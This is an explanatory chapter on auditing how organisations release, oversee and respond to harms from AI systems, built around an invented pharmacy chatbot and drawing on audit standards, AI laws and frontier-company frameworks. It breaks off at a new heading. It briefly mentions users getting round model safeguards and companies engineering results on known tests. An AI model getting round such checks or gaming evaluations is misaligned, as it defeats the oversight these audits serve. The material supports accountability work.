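# Auditing how an organisation deploys AI: release, oversight and response to reported harms

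## What an audit is and what accountability requires

An audit of AI deployment systematically examines what an organisation does with an AI system once people start to use it or are affected by it. The auditor looks at how managers decided to release the system, how staff watch and correct it in use, and what they do when someone reports a harm. The auditor then states in writing whether the organisation kept to a set of rules, standards or promises. Boards, regulators, insurers and business customers have reason to want this statement because few of them can inspect the records themselves. Most of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing, where several terms have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

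In an invented example, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chain rents the chatbot's language model from an AI developer and adds its own instructions and product leaflets. Next to the chat window, the chain promises that a pharmacist will read every report of harmful advice within two working days. A customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The chatbot tells her that she can, she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding, and her daughter emails the chain.

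### The five parts of an audit

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants worldwide. Its *2021 Handbook Volume 3* (2021) treats an audit as one type of "assurance engagement", in which an examiner gathers evidence to give other people more confidence in a piece of information. An assurance engagement consists of an independent examiner, a subject, criteria, evidence and a written conclusion.

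At the pharmacy chain, the examiner might be an accounting firm or the chain's own internal auditors. The subject is the handling of harm reports from March to August, and the criterion is the promise on the website. For evidence, the auditor takes forty harm reports from the customer-service inbox, looks for each one in the pharmacists' log and compares the times. Pharmacists read thirty-one of the forty within two working days, so the auditor concludes that the chain did not keep its promise.

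The examiner's independence depends partly on who will read the report. The IAASB allows the party being examined to be one of the report's intended readers, but not the only one. A review that the chatbot team orders and keeps to itself is therefore not an audit in this sense, even if it is done carefully.

The choice of criteria can change an audit's result. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one examiner might measure by complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by repeat purchases over the next three months. Both are measurable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. If the pharmacy chain had promised only to close every complaint within two days, it might have received a clean report on the same forty messages, because staff can close a message without reading it.

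Researchers often use the word "audit" more loosely. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an empirical study that compares a system's performance with expected behaviour, as part of a broader accountability process. By that definition, a journalist who asks the chatbot five hundred questions has audited it, even though she has not seen the inbox or the log. According to the paper, government economists conducted the first "audit studies" to look for racial discrimination in housing.

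### How an audit differs from its neighbours

Several other activities produce documents that look like audit reports. They differ in what someone actually does.

| Activity | What someone does at the pharmacy chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Puts a thousand questions about drug interactions to the model and counts the wrong answers | An error rate |
| Risk assessment | Works out before launch what could go wrong, for whom and how badly | A ranked list of risks |
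| Monitoring | Watches live conversations and complaint numbers from day to day | Alerts and trends |
| Certification | Confirms that the chatbot meets a published specification | A certificate |
| Audit | Compares what staff did with the rules that bound them | A reasoned conclusion |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluation" as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation, and "verification" as confirming that a specific claim is true. In its scheme, an audit can contain both. Still, an error rate of two per cent is not an audit finding until someone has said what rate is acceptable.

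Certification is often based on an audit, but it can also be based on a company's own assessment. Hartmann and colleagues note that conformity assessments, which test whether a system meets a specification or regulation, can be internal or external. For some high-risk systems in the European Union, the external assessor is a "notified body", which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes as an independent organisation that a member state designates for the purpose.

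Monitoring is normally the operator's job, and the auditor checks whether the operator does it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do some of the monitoring themselves, because an accurate conclusion about a fast-changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Consulting also differs from auditing. A firm that designs the pharmacists' review queue has given advice, and the IAASB warns against calling that kind of report an "audit".

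### Whether a control works, and how sure the auditor is

A control, such as the pharmacists' queue, is a step meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. Auditors first assess its design by asking whether it would catch harmful advice if everyone followed the procedure. They then assess its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked in practice over a period.

To judge the design, the auditor reads the procedure and follows a complaint from arrival to answer. If only reports sent through the thumbs-down button enter the queue, the daughter's email will never reach a pharmacist, even if the pharmacists empty the queue every morning. Suppose instead that the queue takes in every message but nobody covered it during the August holidays. The written procedure will look perfect, and the auditor will find the gap only in the August records. Auditors normally settle the design question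 first, since there is little value in proving that staff faithfully followed a step that could not have worked.

The level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the conclusion gives, depends on how much of this testing the auditor does. For "reasonable" assurance, IAASB requires the auditor to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, for example that the chain reviewed harm reports on time. For "limited" assurance, the auditor does less testing and accepts a higher risk. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, saying roughly that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the chain had missed its deadline, which a hurried reader can easily mistake for the positive opinion.

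Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from raising readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", in the handbook's words, to just short of reasonable assurance. The IAASB does not let an auditor change a reasonable-assurance engagement to a limited one because evidence is missing, for example if the chain has deleted its August logs. The auditor may instead have to issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor reaches no conclusion.

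Brundage and colleagues have adapted the idea to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, and they define four levels. At the lowest, which they call limited assurance, the auditor examines one system over a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's own formal statements. They concede that some other fields would not call this an audit, but in January 2026 they considered it the peak of current practice in AI. The next level takes months and adds release checklists, escalation logs and interviews about how staff make decisions in practice, rather than what the policy prescribes, so the auditor can begin to assess operating effectiveness. The two highest levels were not yet feasible, including the top one, which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

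### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In quality management, a second-party audit is one that a customer carries out on a supplier, as when the pharmacy chain inspects the AI developer. An audit is third-party if the body carrying it out is neither the organisation nor its customer, regardless of who pays.

Hartmann and colleagues instead reserve "third-party" for examiners with no contract with the developer, such as journalists, academics, regulators and affected communities, and class paid contractors as second parties. An accounting firm paid by the pharmacy chain would be a third-party auditor under the first definition but a second-party auditor under theirs. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of independence, and a reader has to find out who chose and paid the auditor.

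Most large organisations that audit themselves use an internal audit function, whose methods developed around company accounts. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which proposes an internal audit process for AI, gives a short history of these methods. When accounting moved onto computers in the 1950s, corporate auditors kept using manual procedures, auditing "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the Equity Funding scandal, in which an American financial company faked insurance policies, pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems. Auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required more attention to financial reporting and fraud.

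The profession's main body is the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), founded in 1941. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (IIA, 2026) puts its membership at more than 265,000. The IIA's "three lines" model groups the people in an organisation by their relation to risk. In the pharmacy case, the first line is the product team and the pharmacists, who run the chatbot and own its risks. The second line is the compliance and clinical-safety staff, who set rules and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two.

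Internal audit is set apart by its direct line to the board. Under the version of the IIA's model that stood until 2026, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and meets the executive without management present. Internal auditors must have unrestricted access to people and data, and must decline to give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. Second-line staff, by contrast, are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line. By that test, a safety team that helps decide whether a chatbot is fit for release belongs to the second line, however critical its members are.

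A new statement on the Three Lines Model replaced the older paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). It kept the core structure, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Practice does not always match the model. Some second-line testing groups now have such developed methods and reports that they often resemble audit functions, as Internal Auditor's *The Three Lines Intertwined* observes. Many organisations have no third line, since internal audit is not compulsory for all of them.

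### What accountability adds

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to an answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is stricter than the meaning companies often imply when they present an audit as proof that they are accountable. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into the same three steps and adds that the consequences can be good or bad for the actor. Writers on AI often leave out some of these steps. Raji and colleagues, for example, use the word to mean being responsible or answerable for a system.

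Suppose the pharmacy chain's internal auditors report to the board that pharmacists missed the deadline for nine of forty harm reports because nobody was covering the queue in August. The audit is competent by every test in the handbook, but it supplies only an honest explanation. The directors note the report and turn to the next item. Nobody questions the head of the chatbot team, nobody's pay or position changes, and the customer who went to hospital gets no apology or money.

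The auditor's finding that the chain broke its promise is a limited judgement, because the auditor measured conduct against a criterion that the chain itself had written. A forum can ask whether two working days is a decent response time for someone who is bleeding, or whether the chain should have launched the chatbot at all. It may also be able to impose consequences, which an auditor cannot. A regulator with the power to impose fines could judge the chain on the same nine cases and penalise it.

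It also matters who hears the explanation, and here it was the board. Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share internal audit results with outsiders, so the daughter who sent the email will probably never learn that anyone looked into it.

### Provider, deployer and the limits of auditing a model

The pharmacy chatbot involves two companies. The AI developer is the provider, which builds a system or puts it on the market. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. One company can be both, as when a developer runs a public chatbot on its own model. Deployment can also be internal. Brundage and colleagues define it as making a system available for direct, economically relevant use by anyone inside or outside the company, even if the company trained no model itself.

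An audit of the developer's model cannot replace an audit of each company that rents it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one part of a system as a finding about the whole. The audited model may behave differently once the chain has added its own instructions, loosened a filter or connected an outdated set of leaflets. The chain's telephone line may run an older version that no auditor has examined. Combining components that are each safe can also produce an unsafe system.

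Some failures leave no trace in the model, such as when no one staffed the pharmacists' queue in August. Raji and colleagues borrow a comparison from environmental studies, that a power plant can produce electricity without interruption while polluting everything around it. Likewise, a chatbot can pass every engineering test while the company ignores complaints about it.

Auditing only the deployer has the opposite weakness. Brundage and colleagues, who limit their own proposal to developers, argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Even if the chain's pharmacists read every harm report within the hour, they could not fix a fault in the developer's model. They would have to forward the daughter's email to the developer, and an auditor with access only to the chain could confirm that they sent it but not what the developer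 did next.

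## What an audit of deployment covers and the standards it uses

An audit of the pharmacy chain's chatbot starts with deciding which parts of its operation to test. Internal auditors usually begin with an "audit universe", a list of everything they could examine separately, and spend most of their time where the remaining risk is highest. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies this method to companies that build the most advanced AI. Gomez, Buick and colleagues take one possible harm, trace the steps that would lead to it, and mark each point where a control should interrupt them. For the pharmacy chain, the steps might be a hurried launch, an outdated leaflet, a wrong answer and an email that no pharmacist reads.

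For most deployed systems, this exercise leads to about eight areas.

| Area | Control | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A named manager approves the launch after the system passes its tests and staff answer objections | Approval ticket, test results, minutes, interviews with objectors | The committee approves the launch while a pharmacist's objection is still open |
| Later changes | Staff retest the system whenever the model, instructions or data change | Change log, version numbers, test results for each version | The developer replaces the underlying model and nobody at the chain retests |
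| Access and use rules | Filters and account limits block forbidden uses | Filter settings, access logs, list of exceptions | A manager loosens a filter for a demonstration and never restores it |
| Monitoring | Staff watch chosen measures and act when one crosses a limit | Alerts, and tickets recording what staff did about them | The dashboard covers speed and uptime but not harmful advice |
| Human oversight | A qualified person can check and overrule the system | Override records, rotas, training records, observation | The reviewer has a few seconds per case and approves everything |
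| Harm reports | Every report reaches someone able to judge it | Inbox, review log, replies, interviews with complainants | Emails and phone calls never enter the queue |
| Incident response | A team contains the failure, finds its cause and tells those affected | Incident log, staff messages, results of practice drills | Routine deletion wipes the conversation before anyone investigates |
| Withdrawal | A named person can switch the system off and knows when to do so | Shutdown test, decision records, list of running copies | The website chatbot stops but the telephone line keeps running |

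Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Minutes contain what the committee chose to write down, staff may mark a ticket "resolved" without reading it, and people in interviews often describe the procedure they learned in training rather than what they do. Auditors therefore compare records that should agree. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether any launch went ahead while a documented safety concern was still open, which means reading the minutes alongside the release log. They also suggest a cryptographic check that customers are using the same model the evaluators tested.

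The deleted conversation in the table comes from a sample finding in the same paper. In it, the auditors find that incident logs keep too little of each conversation and that the company's normal retention schedule deleted key data before the investigation. They rate the problem as medium and recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example ninety days. Nobody in the example broke a rule, but following the retention schedule made the cause of the failure harder to find.

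Release often involves a series of decisions. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations run AI systems, drawing on interviews and workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies. In its scheme, a project moves from a trial to a first usable version and then to a wider rollout. Before each step, it must meet thresholds that the team set in advance. An auditor can check the dates to see whether the team wrote a threshold after seeing the test results, in which case it may have fitted one to the other. The paper also cites a review which found that most monitoring still focuses on technical measures such as speed, accuracy and changes in the incoming data, with much less attention to fairness and privacy.

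Harm reports need their own item on the list. A single customer's internal bleeding may never set off a technical alarm, and the daughter's email may be the only sign that anything went wrong. Gomez and colleagues' example about cyberattacks includes monitoring and incident response but no channel for complaints from the public, which makes sense for the catastrophes they have in mind.

### Five stages designed for the period before launch

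Raji and colleagues divide an internal AI audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate the stages with a fictional consultancy that has adopted five AI principles, including fairness, safety and privacy. One client wants photo booth software that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and another wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

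During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply. They have hardly any contact with the system at this point. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and members of marginalised groups. The worst outcome for the photo booth appears to be an annoyed or excluded customer, whereas a mistake by the screening tool can end in a child's death or the break-up of a family.

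During mapping, the auditors work out who built which part and interview those people. They also start a "failure modes and effects analysis", an engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. The smile detector now looks less harmless, because it may not work for autistic people or for people whose culture treats a photograph as a formal occasion. The screening tool's false alarms can overwhelm staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while the cases it misses can leave children in danger.

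Artifact collection means gathering the project's documents and checking them against a list. Two of these documents describe the technology. A "model card" covers what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a "datasheet" covers where a dataset came from and whom it represents. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs in which about 78 per cent of the people are 45 or younger. If documents are missing, Raji and colleagues allow the auditors to require the product team to write them, or to write some themselves. The second option is hard to reconcile with the rule that internal auditors should not assess their own work.

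During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail. They show the smile detector images designed to confuse it, and find that it works less well for some groups of people. They run a varied set of profiles through the screening tool to see whether it associates race or poverty with abuse. They then rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.

In the reflection stage, auditors compare the results with the consultancy's principles and agree a plan with the engineers. For the photo booth, the plan might be to retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and explain what happens to the pictures. The consultancy could then approve the project. The screening tool is a harder case, and the consultancy may stall or cancel the project. Both clients are fictional, so the examples illustrate the method but don't show that a real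 consultancy would turn down the contract.

Raji and colleagues want companies to audit their systems before launch, so that they find problems before anyone is harmed. Outside audits usually happen too late for that. Raji and colleagues also recommend testing products already on the market, but most of the documents in their framework are predictions about how a system will behave and who might be hurt.

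Such predictions can fail however carefully they are made. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that the data reaching a system changes, that people adapt to what the system tells them, and that new uses emerge after launch. Their examples include Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. They also note that companies can engineer their results on a known test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

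The five stages can still organise an audit of a system in use, but each needs additions. Suppose the photo booths have stood in shopping centres for a year, and franchisees run half of them. During scoping, the auditors now also have to choose a period, say January to June, and decide whether to include the franchised booths. During mapping, they have to include the people who run the booths and answer complaints, as well as the engineers. A customer who cannot get the camera to work will probably complain to the attendant rather than to the consultancy that wrote the software.

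An audit of deployment relies less on design papers and model cards than on records of refunds, complaints, repairs and changes to settings. During testing, the auditor might follow fifty complaints from the photo booth to the consultancy and note where each one stopped. She might also visit a few booths to check that the automatic trigger is still off, since a franchisee with a long queue has a reason to switch it on. At the reflection stage, she compares the pre-launch plan with what the consultancy did. If the engineers retrained the model but autistic customers still cannot get a picture, the company has carried out its plan without solving the problem.

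Vadlamani and colleagues note that once people are using a system, staff have to correct it quickly and generally cannot retrain the whole model. The auditor therefore also asks about interim measures. At the photo booth, someone could disable the trigger and let customers press a button instead. With the screening tool, a caseworker may already have removed a child from home because of a wrong score, and correcting the software would not help that family.

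### What audits of models, systems and governance can show

Gomez and colleagues sort internal audits by whether the auditor examines the AI model, the systems around it, or the organisation's governance. They were considering catastrophic risks at AI developers, but the same division works for the pharmacy chain.

A model-level audit tests how the model behaves and whether its safeguards hold, including against deliberate attempts to get round them. It provides the most direct evidence of danger. At the pharmacy chain, it could show how often the chatbot gives harmful advice about blood thinners, but not whether anyone notices the advice or whether a thief could copy the model. Its findings also go out of date fastest, because developers change their models and users find new ways round the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days,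 so about three would come out between annual audits.

A system-level audit covers the technical and organisational arrangements around the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. The auditor can find out whether an alert reaches a person and whether that person can stop the chatbot on a Sunday, but not how often the chatbot is wrong or whether the chain should have launched it. These findings stay valid somewhat longer than findings about the model itself, because companies replace their logging and access systems less often than their models.

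A governance-level audit examines who may take which decisions, what information they receive, and whether the board oversees them. It is the cheapest of the three because the auditor mostly reads documents and interviews people. Gomez and colleagues also expect its findings to last longest, because companies rarely change who holds authority. They have not measured this, and there are exceptions. They mention that Anthropic, an AI developer, doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth on that scale can create new departments and reporting lines within months.

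The different lifespans suggest different timetables. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit governance and the more stable systems. They reserve audits every three or six months for models and fast-changing controls, because each audit takes weeks of work from both the auditors and the teams being audited. Software can continuously collect and check evidence for some system controls. After an unexpected event, a rapid review can provide limited assurance in six to eight weeks. Although this is quick for an audit, a customer would still wait a long time for an answer.

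Governance audits cost little, cause little disruption and stay valid for longer, but they can also be the most misleading kind of audit if nobody checks the underlying controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Investigators found that Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but had failed to fix known weaknesses in its software, which the attackers used. An auditor who checked only whether the risk register and policies existed would have found both and missed those weaknesses.

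The Equifax example shows that a company can have good paperwork and a failed control at the same time, though it does not show that an auditor had approved Equifax's security. Similarly, the pharmacy chain's board minutes could accurately record the decision to create the pharmacists' queue, even though nobody covered the queue in August.

Gomez and colleagues recommend combining the three levels, although that costs the most. An auditor can do this on a small scale by following up a harm report. Starting from the daughter's email, the auditor can ask the chatbot the same question again, check whether the email reached the pharmacists, and find out whether anyone with authority over the chatbot heard about it. If the chatbot still gives the wrong answer, that is evidence of a fault in the model. By tracing the email, the auditor can also learn whether the queue or the managers failed.

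### Where the criteria come from

People can disagree about which criteria an AI system should meet. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and argued that it was discriminatory. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both statistical claims were correct, and the dispute was about which definition of fairness the tool should meet.

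Some audit criteria set a numerical threshold. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Chatbot safety has no comparable threshold. Much research on AI safety, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", which gives an auditor little to measure.

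Auditors take their criteria from laws, technical standards and the organisation's own promises. These are the main sources for AI deployment as of December 2026, leaving aside the separate audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

| Source | Who follows it | What it requires once a system is in use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Providers of high-risk systems | A quality management system, with procedures for monitoring and for reporting serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
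| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent human oversight, monitoring, log-keeping, and warnings to the provider | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Review of experience from use, and reports of serious incidents to the authorities | With the rules for high-risk systems |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, Commitment 8 | Developers that signed the code | Clear responsibility for managing severe risks, with assurance to the board | Voluntary; the law behind it has applied since 2 August 2025 |
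| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Monitoring, internal audits and correction of failures | Published in 2023; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | Competent and impartial certification audits | Published in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Compliance with the developer's own published framework; incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
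| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Compliance with the developer's own published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. The rules for stand-alone systems, which cover AI in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies now have until December 2027. For AI inside products that already fall under safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is August 2028. An auditor today can use these rules to check whether a company will be ready, but would rarely be able to report a breach.

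One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, the authorities presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the corresponding "harmonised" standard. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems (Article 17), appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in preparation.

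Article 17 leaves an auditor some discretion over how much to expect. As amended, it lets providers scale their quality management to the size of the organisation, but they must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires. A start-up with ten employees would therefore still have to record incidents, but it could use a spreadsheet instead of the special software a bank would buy.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers post-market monitoring, which the Act defines as work by providers to "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems" to see whether they need to take immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider that kept logs but never reviewed them would not meet this definition. The 2024 text of Article 73 gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities in most cases, and less time if someone has died.

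Under Article 26, deployers must, among other things, follow the provider's instructions, keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 regulation amended the articles on either side of this one, but not Article 26. It strengthened the rules on cooperation between companies, under which the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This agreement would be an obvious document for an auditor to request after finding that a deployer or provider forwarded a complaint and got no reply.

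These articles cover reports to authorities in much more detail than replies to people who complain. A provider could file every incident report on time and never reply to the injured person. An exception has applied since 2 December 2026, when bans took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system is not meant to produce such material but foreseeably could, the provider may sell it only with adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the material and "correct observed or reported misuse", so the way a provider handles reports can help decide whether its product is legal.

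Much everyday AI falls outside the high-risk rules. The pharmacy chatbot is not obviously covered unless it counts as a medical device. General consumer and data protection law still applies to the pharmacy chain, but an auditor's most specific criterion for how quickly and how well the chain responds to harm reports may be the promise on its website.

Commitment 8 of the EU code applies to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must decide who is responsible for assessing whether the company identifies, reduces and monitors severe risks properly, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code does not specify who does this work or how. A company could set up an internal audit department or hire an outside firm. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give signatories a presumption that they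 comply with the law.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires regular internal audits and a procedure for correcting failures, and its list of controls includes a way for outsiders to report harm. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, so a certificate may not cover every control. A certificate confirms that the organisation manages AI as the standard describes, but does not certify each chatbot's answers. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifying bodies and adds no criteria for how the organisation should treat a complaint.

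Some American state laws have given companies' own promises more weight. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its own framework, although the law lets it choose many of the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

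Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on condition that legislators clarify it, because she thought it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and gave the state's Department of Financial Services power to make rules and enforce them. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is stricter than California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Both states require reports only of severe events, so neither deadline would help the pharmacy customer.

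### When a company defines "promptly" for itself

Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces its promise of two working days with a statement on its website that it will act "promptly" on reports of harmful advice. An internal procedure defines "promptly" as within thirty working days. The auditor checks another forty reports and finds that pharmacists read all of them in time, most in the fifth week. The auditor now reports full compliance instead of a broken promise, even though customers wait far longer.

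The clean result still shows that the forty reports reached a pharmacist, that the dates in the log match those in the inbox, and that the chain met its limit of thirty working days. Many companies could not show that much. But the auditor has learned nothing about whether thirty working days is prompt for someone who may be bleeding, because the chain had set that limit before the audit began.

A reporting deadline depends on when the period starts as well as how long it lasts. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, December 2025) quotes a description of the New York law under which the 72 hours begin once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. A developer that takes six weeks to reach that conclusion and reports it the next day would appear to be on time. An auditor who wants to know how long people waited has to measure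 from the day the developer received the first report of the incident.

The measured response time depends just as much on which action stops the clock. If an automatic reply counts, the chain can record a response to every report within a second. The chain might also exclude messages that do not contain the word "harm", or change the definition in July and apply the new one to reports from May. The auditor can catch some of this by asking for earlier versions of the procedure and comparing the excluded messages with the included ones.

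Professional standards offer some protection against unsuitable criteria. Before accepting an engagement, an auditor working under the IAASB's rules has to consider whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and whether the intended readers will have access to them. A thirty-day definition hidden in an internal procedure fails the access requirement if customers are among those readers. Its neutrality is more debatable, since the chain could argue that it has few pharmacists and many trivial complaints.

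The same difficulty affects the frameworks that American law now enforces. In December 2025, METR compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Nine set out conditions for halting a deployment, while those of Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA did not. Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards" once a model crossed certain thresholds, whereas xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". An auditor could dispute whether Amazon's safeguards were appropriate, but would struggle to show that xAI had broken a commitment, because it only said what it might do. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules may therefore encourage them to write weaker ones, unless regulators or legislators set a minimum.

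No auditor can solve this alone, but she can look for a standard that the chain did not write for the purpose. A clinician could tell her how quickly someone on blood thinners needs advice after taking ibuprofen. She could ask customers what they understood by "promptly" when they read the website. The chain's other procedures may also help. If it investigates suspected payment fraud within an hour, it will struggle to justify waiting six weeks to investigate a suspected poisoning.

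She can also describe what the company did in enough detail for readers to judge it. If she writes "Pharmacists read all forty reports within thirty working days, most of them in the fifth week", the customer's daughter can decide for herself whether that was prompt. "The company acts promptly on reports of harm" is equally accurate, but by writing it the auditor would be endorsing the chain's own judgement.

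## Auditing the decision to release a system

A release decision is the choice to let people use a new or changed system, or to let a new group use an existing one. Many organisations make this choice at a release gate, where named people must approve the system before it reaches users. At the pharmacy chain, the gate might be a Thursday meeting at which the head pharmacist and the head of digital services must both sign before the chatbot goes online.

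Few managers would launch a new chatbot without approval, but smaller changes skip review more easily. An engineer who rewrites the chatbot's instructions may think of it as editing and not seek approval. A marketing manager who puts the link in a newsletter for parents changes who uses the chatbot without changing the software. Parents then start asking about children's doses, although staff tested the chatbot only with adults in mind.

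A release review can also miss internal use, because employees do not look like users. Pharmacists might consult an unapproved version at the counter for weeks, and its mistakes would affect their customers. AI developers have the same problem with models that their own staff use before launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reviewers urge OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own tests of the model's behaviour. The company had already proposed a check at an even earlier stage in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain training runs.

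### Reconstructing one decision

An auditor can test a release gate by choosing a past release and working out what the people who approved it knew at the time. If the pharmacy chain extended its chatbot to children's medicines on 12 May, for example, the auditor would establish what the approvers knew by that day.

The auditor first establishes which model version, instructions, leaflets and filter settings customers received, then compares them with those in the test report. If the testers finished on 6 May and an engineer rewrote the instructions on 9 May, the testers did not test the version of the chatbot that customers used.

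The auditor lists the test results, risk assessments and messages that the approvers could have seen on 12 May. She checks when each one was created, because staff sometimes write a missing risk assessment after the launch and backdate it. She leaves out anything created later, because a warning looks much clearer once the harm has happened.

The auditor next compares this evidence with the written threshold. The chain's policy allows at most ten seriously harmful answers to a thousand test questions, and the testers found fourteen. If the minutes describe the results as "broadly acceptable", the committee has waived its own rule, and she asks who had the power to do that.

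The auditor also needs the version of the rule that applied when the decision was made, which can be hard to establish. In 2026, OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for severe risks, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the EU AI Act, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). An auditor would have to find out whether anyone had used that exception.

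After checking the threshold, the auditor looks for objections. On 8 May, a pharmacist on the test team wrote in a group chat that the chatbot was giving doses by age when the leaflet gave them by weight. The minutes may not mention this, so the auditor searches the chat and interviews testers whom the committee did not invite. She finds out who answered each objection and the reasons for the answer. The committee may have had a good reason to reject the pharmacist's point. The finding is more serious if nobody with authority saw the point, or if a project manager passed it on as "minor comments from testers".

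Finally, she checks whether any conditions on the approval were met. The committee approved the launch provided that a pharmacist read every conversation about a child for the first fortnight, so she looks for fourteen days of entries in the rota and the review log. Sometimes the conditions matter more than the approval. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI could still release the model, but it needed stronger safeguards. It launched the model that month, so an auditor would concentrate on whether those safeguards were working on launch day.

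### Releases that never reached the gate

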